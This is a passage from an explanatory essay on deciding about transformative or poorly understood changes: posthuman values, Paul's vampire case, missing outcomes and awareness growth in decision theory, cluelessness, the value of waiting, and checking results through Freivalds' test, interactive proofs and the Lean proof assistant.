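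In discussing lifespan, Bostrom suggests that if Beethoven and Goethe had stayed healthy until today, they might have become "rigid old grumps" or reached levels of maturity that we can barely imagine. He infers that there is a serious possibility of something very precious outside the human sphere, and that this possibility gives us reason to find out.

Whether it is a *good* reason depends on the risks. Suppose exploring uses resources worth *c* and has a probability *g* of a gain worth *G* and a probability *h* of a loss worth *L*. On average it is worth *gG* − *hL* − *c*. The valley people can keep *L* small by sending a scout who comes home if she finds only desert. They can also trust her report, because they already know what water and timber are for. People who permanently alter their brains may be unable to go back, and if their wants have changed, they may not want to, even if their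 new state is terrible by their old standards. The argument therefore gives us some reason to take small, reversible steps, but on its own it gives little support to large, irreversible changes. Bostrom also says that exploration must not impose unacceptable risks to humanity's survival.

### Objections to posthuman values

In 2007, the philosopher Nicholas Agar objected to Bostrom's use of Lewis. According to Vaccari's *Why Should We Become Posthuman?* (2019), Agar accepted that Bach's Mass in B Minor may be among a music lover's values before he is able to enjoy it. But he compared Bostrom to someone willing to buy a house "sight unseen". He also pointed out that posthumans with a better sense of smell might come to love the scent of dog excrement. That would not make the scent one of our values now, or give us a reason to make our children like it.

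One could reply that disgust is a poor guide to what is worth enjoying. A child who can't bear the smell of blue cheese may love it at thirty, and no one thinks her taste has been corrupted. This answers the suggestion that the posthumans would be making a mistake, but not Agar's main point. That a changed person would enjoy something isn't enough to show that anyone should make the change, just as nobody owes it to a child to make her like blue cheese. Agar said that Bostrom needed to explain why posthuman experiences would be objectively better.

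In a 2007 letter that Vaccari quotes, Bostrom avoids some of this trouble by saying that if we examine our own values, we will find some that we could fully realise only with posthuman capacities. For example, a historian who wants to follow one city for three centuries would need a very long life. This is a better reason to want such a life than any appeal to unknown values, but it depends on the historian already being able to say what she wants, so it does not help with goods that nobody can describe.

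Agar has a broader reason for keeping to human standards, *species relativism*, the view that experiences which members of one species properly value may have no value for members of another. Blackford (2021), in *Destiny and Desire*, replies that human values don't have to include the value of staying human. People in many societies resent illness, ageing and their own limited powers, so human standards could just as easily count in favour of a change. He also doubts that all humans share many values. Blackford seems to be right, but his argument shows only that people may judge some enhancements to be good by human standards, and to do that they would need to know what those enhancements do.

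In *What is the Good of Transhumanism?*, the political scientist Charles Rubin (2008) argues that although everyone wants to be healthier and happier, what these words mean becomes a new problem for beings very different from us. For instance, we admire compassion partly because we have separate bodies and can suffer, and he doubts we can assume it would be a virtue in beings for whom this was not true. If transhumanists then have to justify their project by appealing to an "ineffable posthuman condition", he says, support for it looks like "an article of faith".

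Rubin's objection is much stronger against distant goals than near ones. A drug that prevents dementia would make people healthier in a sense that everyone understands. Rubin's example of a distant goal is the philosopher David Pearce's hope of redesigning the brains of humans and other creatures so that they are happy all the time. Pearce thinks we would have a duty to spread this happiness to any suffering beings elsewhere in the universe. Rubin asks readers to imagine an alien rescue fleet arriving to do the same for us, and expects that most people would be alarmed. The offer is alarming partly because people would presumably be delighted after the treatment.

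Vaccari makes the most sweeping claim, that an unknown cannot be a reason. He notes that a person can have good reasons to try kite-surfing without knowing what it is like, for example that it is safe and she enjoys flying. He thinks we have no such reasons for becoming posthuman, because the result would depend on countless choices by people with different values, and nobody could calculate whether it would be good. He adds that greater abilities do not guarantee better lives. Parents might give their son a genius for mathematics and find that he would rather drink beer and watch soap operas. Vaccari also cites Cynthia, a character invented by Allen Buchanan and his co-authors, who uses her great emotional intelligence to sell nonexistent properties to pensioners.

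The claim that an unknown can't be a reason is too strong. A locked box in the attic may contain something valuable. We know about that possibility, and it is a reason to open the box even if nobody can guess what is inside. But we are willing to open attic boxes because they have rarely hurt anyone. When people have no idea whether an unknown is more likely to help or harm them, and no easy way to find out, Vaccari is right that it gives them no reason to go ahead.

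### Paul's vampires

L. A. Paul's *Transformative Experience* (2014) combines these difficulties in a single decision, whether to take your one chance to become a vampire. The change is painless and permanent, and it will make you strong and very long-lived. Your friends have all done it, and they say that they love it and that you cannot understand what it is like until you join them. Becoming a vampire may also change what you want, which makes it a transformative experience.

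In standard decision theory, a person multiplies the value of each possible outcome by its probability, adds up the results for each option, and chooses the option with the highest total. Suppose you could become a vampire. Staying human is worth 50 to you, and there is a 1% chance that the change will kill you, which you value at 0. If life as a vampire is worth *x*, the change is worth 0.99*x* on average, so you should make it if *x* is more than about 50.5. But you have no way of working out *x*. Usually you would imagine the life and see how much you liked it, but on Paul's account you can't imagine this one. Learning more about the probabilities won't help, because you still won't know *x*.

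Paul thinks that you can rationally choose to become a vampire to discover what that life is like and who you would become, or refuse because you don't care to find out. But she doesn't think you can make the choice by comparing how the two lives would feel.

Every vampire used to be human, so vampires have experienced both lives, while humans have experienced only one. Vampires therefore seem to be the judges Mill wanted, and if almost all of them prefer being vampires, his test seems, surprisingly, to favor becoming one. Mill might still ask whether they can enjoy a sunny afternoon as much as they used to. If the change destroyed that ability, they would be in the same position as the man who has lost his taste for poetry.

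### Testimony and changing selves

Several philosophers have replied that you can learn what a life would be worth to you without being able to imagine it. Tom Dougherty, Sophie Horowitz and Paulina Sliwa argued in 2015 that the reports of people who have had an experience can be evidence of its value. People already choose restaurants this way, and experiments suggest that a stranger's report can predict a person's enjoyment better than a description can. Richard Pettigrew showed how to put this kind of evidence into the calculation, by treating the value as one more thing that the chooser is uncertain about. If 80 of 100 vampires who used to be much like you rate their lives at 90 and the other 20 rate theirs at 10, you might expect a value of

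0.8 × 90 + 0.2 × 10 = 74.

After allowing for the 1% risk of death, the change is worth about 73, and you should make it.

Paul worries that someone who relies on statistics like these no longer makes the decision from her own point of view. This doesn't seem a serious objection, since few people think a patient gives up her own point of view by asking a surgeon how many operations succeed. A more serious worry is that the experience may have changed the standards of the people who report on it. Members of a cult may sincerely rate their lives at 90. An outsider can learn from their testimony that she would probably be glad if she joined, but she may not think that being glad in that way would be good for her.

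Pettigrew takes up this problem in *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019). He treats a person's past, present and future selves rather like members of a group who have to decide something together, and takes a weighted average of how much each of them values an outcome. The man who loves the city and is thinking of moving to a village can serve as an example. Suppose that his present self and his future city self both value staying at 60. His present self values moving at only 20, but if he moves, his future village self will value it at 80. Leaving out his past selves to keep the sum short, and giving the future self a weight of *w*, staying scores 60 and moving scores

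20(1 − *w*) + 80*w* = 20 + 60*w*.

He should move if *w* is more than two thirds.

The method doesn't determine what *w* should be. Pettigrew leaves people considerable freedom in setting the weights, so two people with identical prospects can reasonably make opposite choices. The method also requires the man to measure the satisfactions of his different selves on one scale, which is about as difficult as comparing the satisfactions of different people. Still, if a friend knew all the same facts and thought he should stay, the method would make clear what they disagreed about.

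Blackford points out that people make transformative choices all the time, such as having children or training as doctors. These choices are manageable partly because we can watch parents and doctors and form some idea of how we might change. We may also value being open to change. But the first people to enhance themselves radically would have nobody to watch. Blackford, borrowing a distinction from the philosopher Agnes Callard, says they would be having an adventure, like a young American who goes to Europe to "find herself", whereas a medical student *aspires* to something she has seen. He recommends starting with moderate enhancements and stopping at intervals to take stock.

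### A new sense

To compare these views, suppose a surgeon can implant a device that lets people sense radio waves. The experience is as different from sight and hearing as they are from each other, and no human has ever had it. The surgeon offers the first implant to Maya, a violinist. The implant is permanent, and nobody knows whether Maya will still care about the violin once she has it.

If the implant would help Maya find buried cables, she can count that as an ordinary benefit. The philosophers disagree about the experience itself. Mill could tell her nothing yet, because nobody has had the experience and can judge it. Railton could say that there may already be a fact about whether it would be good for her, but that only an imaginary Maya who has had the sense would know it. Rosati would wonder whether that Maya is enough like her to be a good adviser. Bostrom could say that the experience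 may already be one of her values, perhaps because she enjoys subtle patterns of sound so much. Agar would worry that she might lose the music, which she certainly values now. Vaccari would tell her that an experience nobody can describe gives her no reason to have the operation.

Paul would let Maya acquire the sense out of curiosity. Pettigrew would ask her to estimate how much she might value it, but she has almost nothing to base the estimate on. Suppose she thinks a life with the sense is equally likely to be worth 90 or 10, which averages to 50. If her present life is also worth 50, any small change in her guess will change the decision.

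Suppose that Maya declines, and that five years later 200 other people have a newer implant that they can switch off. They could serve as Mill's judges, provided that they still enjoy what they used to enjoy. They could also compare life with and without the sense repeatedly and in either order, which would answer part of Sobel's objection. Lewis's distinction between craving something and valuing it would also be useful. Someone who panics after five minutes without the sense may only crave it. If a wearer has left it off for a month, no longer misses it, and still wishes to be a person who wants it, that is better evidence that she values it.

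Maya could then talk to the violinists among them. If nine out of ten had stopped playing and were glad they had, she would have a good idea of what would happen to her, but she would still have to decide how much their gladness should count.

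## Decision theory when some outcomes are missing from the model

Maya knew that she was unsure how much she would value a new sense. People who introduce a new pesticide may not even know what they are unsure about, because nobody has thought of some of its effects. Decision theory has trouble with such cases because its standard method starts from a list of everything that might happen.

If an act *A* can lead to *n* outcomes, with probabilities *p*<sub>1</sub> to *p*<sub>*n*</sub> and values *u*<sub>1</sub> to *u*<sub>*n*</sub>, its expected utility is

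EU(*A*) = *p*<sub>1</sub>*u*<sub>1</sub> + *p*<sub>2</sub>*u*<sub>2</sub> + … + *p*<sub>*n*</sub>*u*<sub>*n*</sub>.

The probabilities have to add up to 1, which makes sense only if one of the listed outcomes is certain to occur. Anyone who uses the formula therefore needs a complete list of outcomes, with a probability and a value for each. She also needs to have thought of the acts open to her, since she can't rank any she has missed.

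*Beyond Uncertainty*, by the philosophers Steele and Stefánsson, uses an example from 1920s Australia, where an invasive cactus called the prickly pear was spreading. An imaginary conservationist can release a moth that may eat the cactus, or keep uprooting it by hand. She lists two possibilities, that the moth will eat the cactus and that it won't. Her probabilities add up to 1 and she can value every outcome on her list, so she can easily apply the formula. But it hasn't occurred to her that the moth might eat native plants and become a pest itself. The real moth did destroy the cactus, but the cane toads that Australians released in 1935 to eat beetles in sugar cane became a pest.

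A good result doesn't show that the list of possible outcomes was complete. When Iceland built its first hydropower plant in 1904, some people thought imported coal was a reasonable alternative. The decision-makers chose hydropower without considering that burning coal would warm the climate, which now seems one of the best reasons for their choice.

### Unawareness and low probability

Being unaware of a possibility is different from giving it a very low probability. Someone who gives a meteorite strike a probability of one in a billion can decide that it isn't worth insuring against, and she can raise the figure if an astronomer warns her. She can do neither with a possibility she has never thought of. Steele and Stefánsson count a person as aware of a possibility only if she could take it into account in the decision at hand without further evidence or reflection. By this test, a traveller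 who has forgotten about the last bus is unaware of it, just as early industrialists were unaware of climate change.

Unawareness is also different from giving something a probability of zero. French doctors in Panama stood the legs of hospital beds in bowls of water to keep ants out, and the mosquitoes that carry yellow fever bred in the bowls. The doctors knew about the bowls and the fever but did not think that one could lead to the other. *Reverse Bayesianism* (Karni and Vierø, 2010) contrasts this with Columbus, who could not have listed a new continent among the possible outcomes of his voyage.

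In *Bayesian* theory, the standard account of how evidence should change probabilities, a person who learns that *E* is true replaces her probability for *H* with

P(*H* given *E*) = P(*H* and *E*) / P(*E*).

Learning of this kind can rule out possibilities, but it can't add new ones. It also can't raise a possibility's probability from zero, because if P(*H*) is zero, so is P(*H* and *E*).

A model that omits a single consequence can miss most of the possible states of the world. Karni and Vierø define a state by what each available act would lead to. With two acts, adding a third possible consequence to an original two raises the number of states from four to nine. With ten acts, it raises the number from 1,024 to 59,049, so the original list contained fewer than 2% of the states. These counts don't show how likely the missing states are, and most of them may be too improbable to matter.

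People can also become aware of new possibilities that are compatible with the old ones. Steele and Stefánsson's *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness* describes someone who expects a film to be in French or German and to be a thriller or a comedy. If she realises that the film might be a drama, she has *expanded* her list. If she realises that the language might be easy or hard to follow, she has *refined* it, by splitting each old possibility in two.

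### The catch-all

An obvious remedy is to add a *catch-all*, an entry for "something I have not thought of". Suppose a new crop treatment is worth 10 if one of the results people have thought of occurs, which has a probability of 0.9, and *u* if something else happens. Its expected value is

0.9 × 10 + 0.1*u* = 9 + 0.1*u*.

If leaving the crops alone is worth 0, the treatment is better only if *u* is above −90. The farmer therefore has to judge whether something she can't describe would be more than nine times as bad as the usual result is good.

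She can estimate the probability. If 5 of the last 50 comparable treatments had effects that nobody had listed, 0.1 is a reasonable guess. The value is harder to estimate because we usually work out how bad something is from what it consists of. A flood is bad because it drowns animals and ruins houses, but the catch-all doesn't describe any specific effects. Mistakes about the probability also matter. If the probability were 0.01, *u* would have to be below −990 for the treatment to be the worse choice, but if it were 0.5, *u* would only have to be below −10.

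Steele and Stefánsson discuss the proposal to cool the planet by spraying reflective particles into the stratosphere. A policy-maker might favour spraying under every possibility she can list and still decide against it because of the possibilities she can't. An observer could infer from her choice that she thinks the unlisted results of spraying would be much worse than those of not spraying, but she can't use this inference to form her opinion in the first place.

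Not spraying can have unlisted results too. If the farmer's untreated crops also have a 0.1 chance of some unlisted result worth *v*, and are otherwise worth 0, spraying is the worse choice only if *u* is more than 90 below *v*. People who count the unknown dangers of a new technology but not those of the present situation will be too cautious.

In *Awareness of Unawareness*, Karni and Vierø (2014) include a "utility of the unknown" in their model, which could supply a value for *u*. It is high for people excited by the unknown and low for people frightened by it. This may describe how people choose, but the farmer's fear is not evidence about her crops. Steele and Stefánsson think she can find a better value by looking at the past. In their example, the policy-maker gives the catch-all a negative value because the unforeseen results of major technological changes have often disrupted nature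 and society.

This approach seems more sensible, though the past is hard to interpret. Someone who thinks of leaded petrol will estimate a lower value than someone who thinks of penicillin. Rare disasters also make averages unreliable. If 49 surprises out of 50 are harmless and one is worth −10,000, the average is −200, but anyone whose records omit the disaster will conclude that surprises are harmless.

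Some philosophers doubt that a catch-all makes sense. To say what "everything else" covers, a person would seem to need some idea of the full set of possibilities, which she doesn't have. Steele and Stefánsson credit Alan Hájek with this way of putting the problem. But de Canson argues in *The Nature of Awareness Growth* that Bayesians can use catch-alls, and that becoming more aware means becoming better at telling possibilities apart.

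For practical decisions, a catch-all need only stand for what the person suspects she has left out. People often use such entries. Someone deciding whether to cycle to work may allow for "some unusual incident on the road" without listing swooping magpies. She can give the entry a value because she knows roughly what such incidents do to cyclists. A catch-all becomes less helpful as she knows less about the kind of surprise she might face.

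### Changing one's mind after a discovery

Sooner or later somebody may fill in part of the catch-all. Suppose a gardener finds holes in her lettuces and gives slugs a probability of 0.6 and caterpillars 0.4. Then a neighbour mentions pigeons, which had never occurred to her. She can't use the ordinary Bayesian rule because she had no probability for pigeons to update. Karni and Vierø proposed a different rule, *reverse Bayesianism*, which tells her to keep the ratios between her old probabilities. If P stands for her probabilities before the discovery and P<sup>+</sup> for those after it, then for any two of the old possibilities *A* and *B*,

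P<sup>+</sup>(*A*) / P<sup>+</sup>(*B*) = P(*A*) / P(*B*).

If she gives pigeons 0.2, she has 0.8 left to divide between slugs and caterpillars in the old ratio of three to two. Slugs get 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48 and caterpillars get 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.32. She has to work out the 0.2 herself, because the rule covers only the old possibilities.

If the rule is right, discovering a new possibility could never reverse a choice between two acts that do equally well if that possibility is true. This helps people who must act before their lists are complete. Suppose slug traps would save 100 lettuces if slugs are to blame, a spray would save 100 if caterpillars are, and neither would save any if a pigeon is. Before the neighbour spoke, the gardener expected to save 60 lettuces with the traps and 40 with the spray. Afterwards she expects to save 48 and 32, so the traps are still better.

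But there are convincing counterexamples. In one from Steele and Stefánsson, a man's partner says she has to work late, and he then sees her enter his best friend's house. He concludes that they are probably having an affair. Another friend suggests that they may be planning a surprise party for his birthday. Suppose he first gave an affair a probability of 0.8 and mere friendship 0.2. If he now gives the party 0.5, he might reasonably reduce the affair to 0.4 and a friendly visit for some other reason to 0.1. People planning a party are friends too, so friendship now has a probability of 0.6. He used to think an affair was four times as likely as friendship, but now he thinks friendship is more likely.

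One could restrict the rule to cases where the new possibility does not affect how the old ones compare. *Awareness growth and dispositional attitudes* (Mahtani, 2020) uses two cases with the same formal structure to show that this is not enough. In one, you are staying in a flat that Bob rents from a landlord who also lives there. You hear singing in the shower and think it equally likely to be Bob or the landlord. Then it occurs to you that there may be another tenant. It seems reasonable to give the landlord 0.4, Bob 0.4 and the other tenant 0.2, which raises the probability that the singer is a tenant from 0.5 to 0.6.

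In the other case, somebody is about to toss a fair ten-pence coin, and you believe that the tails side always shows a lion. You give heads and the lion a probability of 0.5 each. Then you learn that some of these coins show Stonehenge instead. If you responded as you did in the flat, you would give heads 0.4, the lion 0.4 and Stonehenge 0.2, and so believe that a fair coin lands tails 60% of the time. You should leave heads at 0.5 and take Stonehenge's share from the lion.

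Your probabilities before the two discoveries were the same, so no rule based only on them can give the right answer in both cases. Mahtani suggests that you already had attitudes towards possibilities you had not consciously considered. You might be only mildly surprised to meet another tenant in what looked like communal accommodation, but astonished to meet one in a small flat you had visited for years. These attitudes could explain why people with the same conscious probabilities should respond differently.

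Defenders of the rule can reply that such cases combine two changes, greater awareness and ordinary learning. *Unforeseen Evidence* (2019) presents a formal model in which a person's new beliefs may reflect both, and the old ratios hold throughout only if the ordinary learning changes nothing. Steele and Stefánsson object that often nothing prompts the supposed ordinary learning. For example, the man whose friend suggests a party has no new evidence about his partner.

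In *Awareness revision and belief extension*, Roussos (2024) answers Mahtani by separating growth in awareness into two stages. He argues that philosophers need an account of how a person revises what she is aware of before they can state a rule for extending her beliefs. That seems right, but it moves much of the difficulty to the first stage, where she has to know that the design on a coin doesn't affect how it lands. Karni, Valenzuela-Stookey and Vierø (2020) generalised the original model so that a discovery can also rule out states a person used to think possible.

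Someone choosing a technology therefore can't count on her current ranking to hold after a later discovery, even one that affects both options equally. If talk of pigeons reminds the gardener that slugs leave slime, and she has seen no slime, she should probably put the traps away.

### Whether unknown effects cancel out

Missing outcomes are most troublesome for someone who cares about all the consequences of her acts, however distant. The philosopher James Lenman argued that such a person has almost no idea what those consequences will be, a problem philosophers now call *cluelessness*. For example, helping an old lady across the road might delay a driver, change which children are born, and lead to a murderous dictator in the next century.

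The philosopher Hilary Greaves replies in *Cluelessness* that the problem is harmless in simple cases like this. *Not* helping the old lady might also produce a dictator, and we have no reason to think either story is more likely. If we give them equal probabilities, they cancel out, and we can decide based on the effects we foresee.

We can make this argument without listing the stories. Let *d* be the expected value of the unlisted effects of helping minus that of the unlisted effects of not helping. If nothing we know distinguishes the two acts in this respect, swapping them should not change our estimate. Swapping them turns *d* into −*d*, so *d* must equal −*d*, which means *d* is zero.

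The argument fails if we know something relevant that distinguishes the acts, and even slight knowledge can matter. Suppose that helping the old lady is worth 1 and a dictator is worth minus one billion. If helping her raised the chance of a dictator by one in a hundred million, the expected loss of 10 would outweigh the benefit, and we should not help her. We have no reason to suspect such a difference in her case. But the argument fails for releasing a moth, because we know that this puts a new species into an ecosystem and that carrying on as before does not.

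Greaves calls cases *complex* when there are reasons to expect distant effects in both directions and the reasons on one side don't match those on the other. For instance, a charity that saves children's lives may also affect population size. A larger population might mean more inventors or more pressure on farmland, and it would be arbitrary to assume the two effects are exactly equal. *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* (2019) argues that the distinction between simple and complex cases fails, which would leave even the old lady's case in doubt.

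DiGiovanni (2025), in *3. Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness*, proposes to judge strategies by their "unawareness-inclusive expected value", which accounts for consequences that nobody has thought of. He argues that impartial altruists, who give equal weight to effects on everyone at all times, can't compare their strategies by this standard and should suspend judgement about which is better.

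A simplified example shows how this differs from a tie. Suppose charity A's foreseeable effects are 10 points better than charity B's, and A's unlisted effects could be anywhere from 50 points worse to 50 points better than B's. If the unlisted effects cancelled out, A would be better by 10. But if nothing justifies choosing zero or any other number in the range, A's overall advantage could be anything from −40 to +60, and we can't say which charity is better. Making A's foreseeable effects one point better would break a tie, but here it only moves the range to between −39 and +61, so we still can't say which is better.

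DiGiovanni restated the argument in *Cluelessness* (2026) and asked for criticism. *A challenge to Premise 1 of the unawareness argument* replies that his premise concerns the verdict of a better-informed evaluator, which we might work out indirectly, without listing the consequences ourselves. People do this in other fields, as when a chess spectator infers from Stockfish's past wins that its move is good. But nobody has a record of which charities turned out best over ten thousand years, so the altruist lacks the evidence that makes the spectator's inference reasonable.

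DiGiovanni's conclusion seems hard to avoid for someone who tries to count every future effect and whose options differ in ways that might matter. It is much less of a problem for people with more limited aims. A patient choosing between two operations mostly wants to know how she will fare over the next few decades, and thousands of earlier patients may have had the same operations. No clear line separates a list of outcomes that is complete enough to act on from one that is too crude, so people will disagree about the cases in between.

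### The value of waiting

Someone who can't complete her list may be able to postpone the decision. Consider a technology that people can't give up once they adopt it, and that is equally likely to be worth +100 or −120. Adopting it now is worth

0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × (−120) = −10.

Never adopting it is worth 0, so if these are the only choices, people should refuse. But suppose that they can wait, at a cost of 5, until they know which case they are in. Half the time they will adopt the technology and gain 100, and half the time they will refuse it and gain nothing. Waiting is therefore worth

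0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 0 − 5 = 45.

Waiting helps only if somebody can tell the two cases apart at the end of the wait. If nobody can, adopting is still worth −10, so people should refuse, and they have lost 5 by waiting.

Imperfect knowledge can also be worth waiting for. Suppose that after the wait, experts can identify the right case with probability *a*, whichever case it is. If people follow their advice, the expected value is

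0.5*a* × 100 − 0.5(1 − *a*) × 120 − 5 = 110*a* − 65.

If experts are right 80% of the time, waiting is worth 23. If they are right less than about 59% of the time, people would do better to refuse at the start. Waiting also has no value if experts become more confident without becoming more accurate, as may happen. An owner whose engine was replaced needlessly could wait for years and still think she had got a good repair.

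Waiting can also let someone decide without knowing the catch-all's value. The farmer's treatment was worth 9 + 0.1*u*, and she had no idea what *u* was. If she can wait until the unlisted result is known, at a loss of 5, she can refuse the treatment if that result is bad. She then expects at least 0.9 × 10 − 5 = 4, however far below zero *u* may be. Compared with acting at once, she gives up at most 5, and she does better if *u* is below −50. She now has to guess only whether she will recognise a bad result in time, not how bad it will be.

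Waiting works only if the surprise comes to light before she commits herself. Steele and Stefánsson expect people to discover new side effects of cooling the planet if they try it on a large scale, and a century of waiting might not reveal those effects. People may instead have to introduce a technology on a small scale first. Reversibility can then replace waiting. If people could recognise the bad case after adopting the technology, and reverse the adoption with a total loss of 10 instead of 120, adopting it at once would be worth 0.5 × 100 − 0.5 × 10 = 45, the same as waiting.

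People who wait also have to trust their later judgement. Steele and Stefánsson imagine someone who wants to go to the beach. She gives sunny and cloudy weather a probability of 0.4 each, and gives 0.2 to some kind of weather she hasn't thought of. If she expects to prefer staying at home once she knows what the third kind is, it would be odd for her to pay now to make sure that she goes, because she would be paying to act on less information. Steele and Stefánsson make an exception for transformative experiences, which would change her in some fundamental way. She might then reasonably refuse to leave the decision to her later self.

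The loss from waiting can be hard to estimate. In the example, waiting is better than refusing as long as this loss is less than 50. If the technology is a vaccine, the lives lost during a year's delay may far exceed that, and under proposals for a "long reflection", humanity would postpone some decisions for much longer. Delay can also have results that are missing from the model. For example, while a country spends ten years studying a barrage, floods may destroy the town it was meant to protect.

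## Checking a result without understanding it

Waiting is worthwhile only if someone can tell a good result from a bad one at the end. That person may not need to know how the result came about. A hard sudoku can take an hour to fill in, but anyone who knows the rules can check a finished grid in a minute or two.

### Freivalds' test

In the 1970s, the Latvian computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds found a quick way to check the multiplication of two *matrices*, or tables of numbers. To get the entry in the first row and second column of the product, one multiplies the numbers in the first row of the first table by the matching numbers in the second column of the second, then adds up the results. Doing this for every entry is a lot of work when the tables are large.

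Let *A* have the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and let *B* have the rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). Their product has the rows (19, 22) and (43, 50). Suppose a supplier delivers a table *C* with 51 in place of 50. The customer tosses a coin for each column and writes 1 for heads and 0 for tails, which gives her a list *r*. She multiplies *B* by *r*, multiplies *A* by the answer, and compares the result with *C* times *r*. If *C* is right, they must agree. With two heads,

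*A*(*Br*) = *A*(11, 15) = (41, 93), but *Cr* = (41, 94),

so she catches the error. She also catches it with (0, 1) but misses it with (1, 0) and (0, 0), so her chance here is exactly one half.

Each round has at least a one-half chance of exposing a wrong table. For any wrong entry, the possible lists can be paired so that the two in each pair differ only in the toss for that entry's column. Changing that toss changes the gap between the two results in that row by the size of the error, so the gap can't be zero for both lists, and at least one of them exposes the error. The chance that ten independent rounds all miss a wrong table is therefore at most 1 in 2<sup>10</sup> = 1,024.

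For tables with a thousand rows and columns, the ordinary method takes a billion multiplications, while ten rounds of the test take about thirty million. The customer does not learn the correct product, or even which entry is wrong. She also must keep her tosses secret until she has the table. A supplier who knew she would use (1, 0) could put any numbers in the second column without being caught.

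### Interactive proofs

In 1985, Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff introduced *interactive proofs*, in which a verifier with little computing power questions a powerful prover whom she does not trust. For example, a woman who can't tell red from green has two balls that look identical to her, and a friend claims that their colours differ. She hides them behind her back, tosses a coin to decide whether to swap them, shows them again and asks him whether she did. If the balls are the same colour, he can only guess, and his chance of guessing right twenty times in a row is less than one in a million. If he answers correctly all twenty times, she can be nearly certain that the colours differ, even though she still can't see the difference.

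The same approach works for calculations that are far too long for the verifier. Suppose a formula *g* has 40 variables, each of which can be 0 or 1, and the prover claims to know the sum of *g* over all the combinations. There are about a trillion of them. A version with two variables shows how she can test his claim. Let

*g*(*x*, *y*) = *x* + 2*y* + 3*xy*.

Its four values are 0, 1, 2 and 6, so the true sum is 9, but the prover says it is 10.

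1. The verifier asks him to add up the values for *y* = 0 and *y* = 1 and give the answer as a formula in *x*. The true formula is 5*x* + 2. Its values at *x* = 0 and *x* = 1 add up to 9, so he has to send a false one, such as 6*x* + 2, whose values add up to 10.
2. She picks a random whole number from 0 to 100, say 7, and puts it in place of *x*. His formula gives 44, but the true one gives 37. He now has to defend the false claim that *g*(7, 0) + *g*(7, 1) = 44.
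3. She asks for *g*(7, *y*) as a formula in *y*. The true formula is 23*y* + 7. To reach 44, he sends 30*y* + 7.
4. She picks another random number, say 4. His formula gives 127. She works out *g*(7, 4) herself, gets 99, and knows that he lied.

Two different straight lines meet at most once, so each false formula agrees with the true one for at most one of the verifier's 101 numbers. The prover has two chances to get lucky, so a false claim goes undetected less than 2% of the time. With 40 variables and a formula of this kind, the verifier needs 40 rounds and has to work out *g* only once. She can reduce the risk of being fooled by picking her numbers from a larger range.

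In 1990, Adi Shamir built on this method to prove that a weak verifier can check any answer that a computer could find using a modest amount of memory, even if finding it took longer than the age of the universe. For instance, she could learn which player wins from a given position in the board game Hex, on a board too large for her to explore every possible game.

These guarantees hold against every false claim, however clever the prover is, because the verifier makes her random choices after he has committed himself. Few people who review plans have guarantees this strong.

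### Why goodness has no such test

Each of these tests needs an exact specification. Freivalds' test checks whether a table equals *A* times *B*, and people who know arithmetic will agree on whether it does. Nobody has written a comparably exact rule for deciding whether an outcome is good.

Suppose a town council wants a good bus service. It asks for a stop within 400 metres of every home and an average wait under ten minutes, and a computer can check any timetable against both conditions. A timetable could pass by running empty buses every two minutes all night, which lowers the average, while commuters wait forty minutes at eight in the morning. The councillors would notice and add a rush-hour condition. The next timetable might meet all three conditions and still fail in some way they hadn't considered. The conservationist with her moth was in the same position, because her list of outcomes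 had seemed complete to her.

The computer can't be used to check whether the councillors' conditions capture what they want, because it would need a second specification to compare them with, and the councillors would have to judge that one too. They may also disagree about how to weigh a pensioner's long walk against a commuter's lost time, and calculation can't settle that disagreement.

Partial specifications are still useful. If a bridge meant for lorries can't carry forty tonnes, engineers can reject it on that ground alone, without being able to say everything that makes a bridge good.

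### Proofs that nobody can survey

Mathematicians have exact specifications, so they can accept results they don't understand. By the four-colour theorem, four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that neighbouring countries have different colours. In 1976, Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken showed that a smallest map needing five colours would have to contain one of nearly two thousand arrangements of countries. They then used more than a thousand hours of computer time to show that none could occur in such a map.

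The philosopher Thomas Tymoczko objected in 1979 that a proof should be *surveyable*, meaning that a mathematician can go through it and see that it works. No human could survey the computer's part of the proof of the four-color theorem. In his view, people who accept the theorem therefore rely on something like an experiment, and they have changed what "proof" means.

Ruelle (2022) observes in *The Nature of Properly Human Mathematics* that people can understand the four-colour theorem even though its proof escapes them. Ruelle also quotes the mathematician Pierre Deligne, who says that a proof has two uses, to make sure a statement is true and to help us understand it. Tymoczko's objection is much stronger for the second use than for the first. Long human proofs are also hard to survey. The classification of finite simple groups, a catalogue of the basic building blocks of symmetry, fills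 tens of thousands of pages, and no human had fully understood it, according to Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*. When the company Axiom Math translated the proof into computer code in November 2026, it reported 96 minor errors in 47 published papers.

Expert referees can also remain unsure about a proof. In 1998, Thomas Hales and Samuel Ferguson announced a proof of the Kepler conjecture, which says that no way of stacking equal spheres is denser than the way grocers pile oranges. Xataka's *Si la pregunta es cómo podemos saber que una solución matemática* reports that twelve referees worked on it for four years and then said they were 99% sure. Hales started a project to have a computer check every step, and finished it in 2014.

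He used a *proof assistant*, a program that checks proofs written in a formal language. The best known today is Lean, which Leonardo de Moura began at Microsoft in 2013, according to the blog Computational Complexity (2026). A person or machine writing a proof can use shortcuts, which Lean expands into very small steps. A small part of the program called the *kernel* then checks that each step follows from the earlier ones by fixed rules. Xataka compares the kernel to an auditor who can tell whether the accounts balance without knowing the business.

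Lean (2026), the project's own site, describes a case from before the recent AI results. Peter Scholze, a Fields Medal-winning mathematician, still had "some small lingering doubts" about one of his theorems. A team led by Johan Commelin checked the proof in Lean and simplified it without fully understanding it.

A program that checks proofs can have bugs too. *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026) reports that in July 2026 a false disproof of a famous conjecture got past both Lean's official kernel, which checks its proofs, and an outdated version of an independent kernel, because each had a bug. Lean's developers have since added a kernel called con-leche. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) explains that Claude, Anthropic's AI model, wrote con-leche and proved it consistent under close human supervision. The official kernel checked that proof,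 which assumes that ordinary set theory is consistent. Con-leche could still go wrong if the software that runs it has a bug, so the developers made a second version in another programming language. A false proof would now have to exploit different flaws in several programs at once, which seems very unlikely but isn't impossible.

### The papers of October 2026

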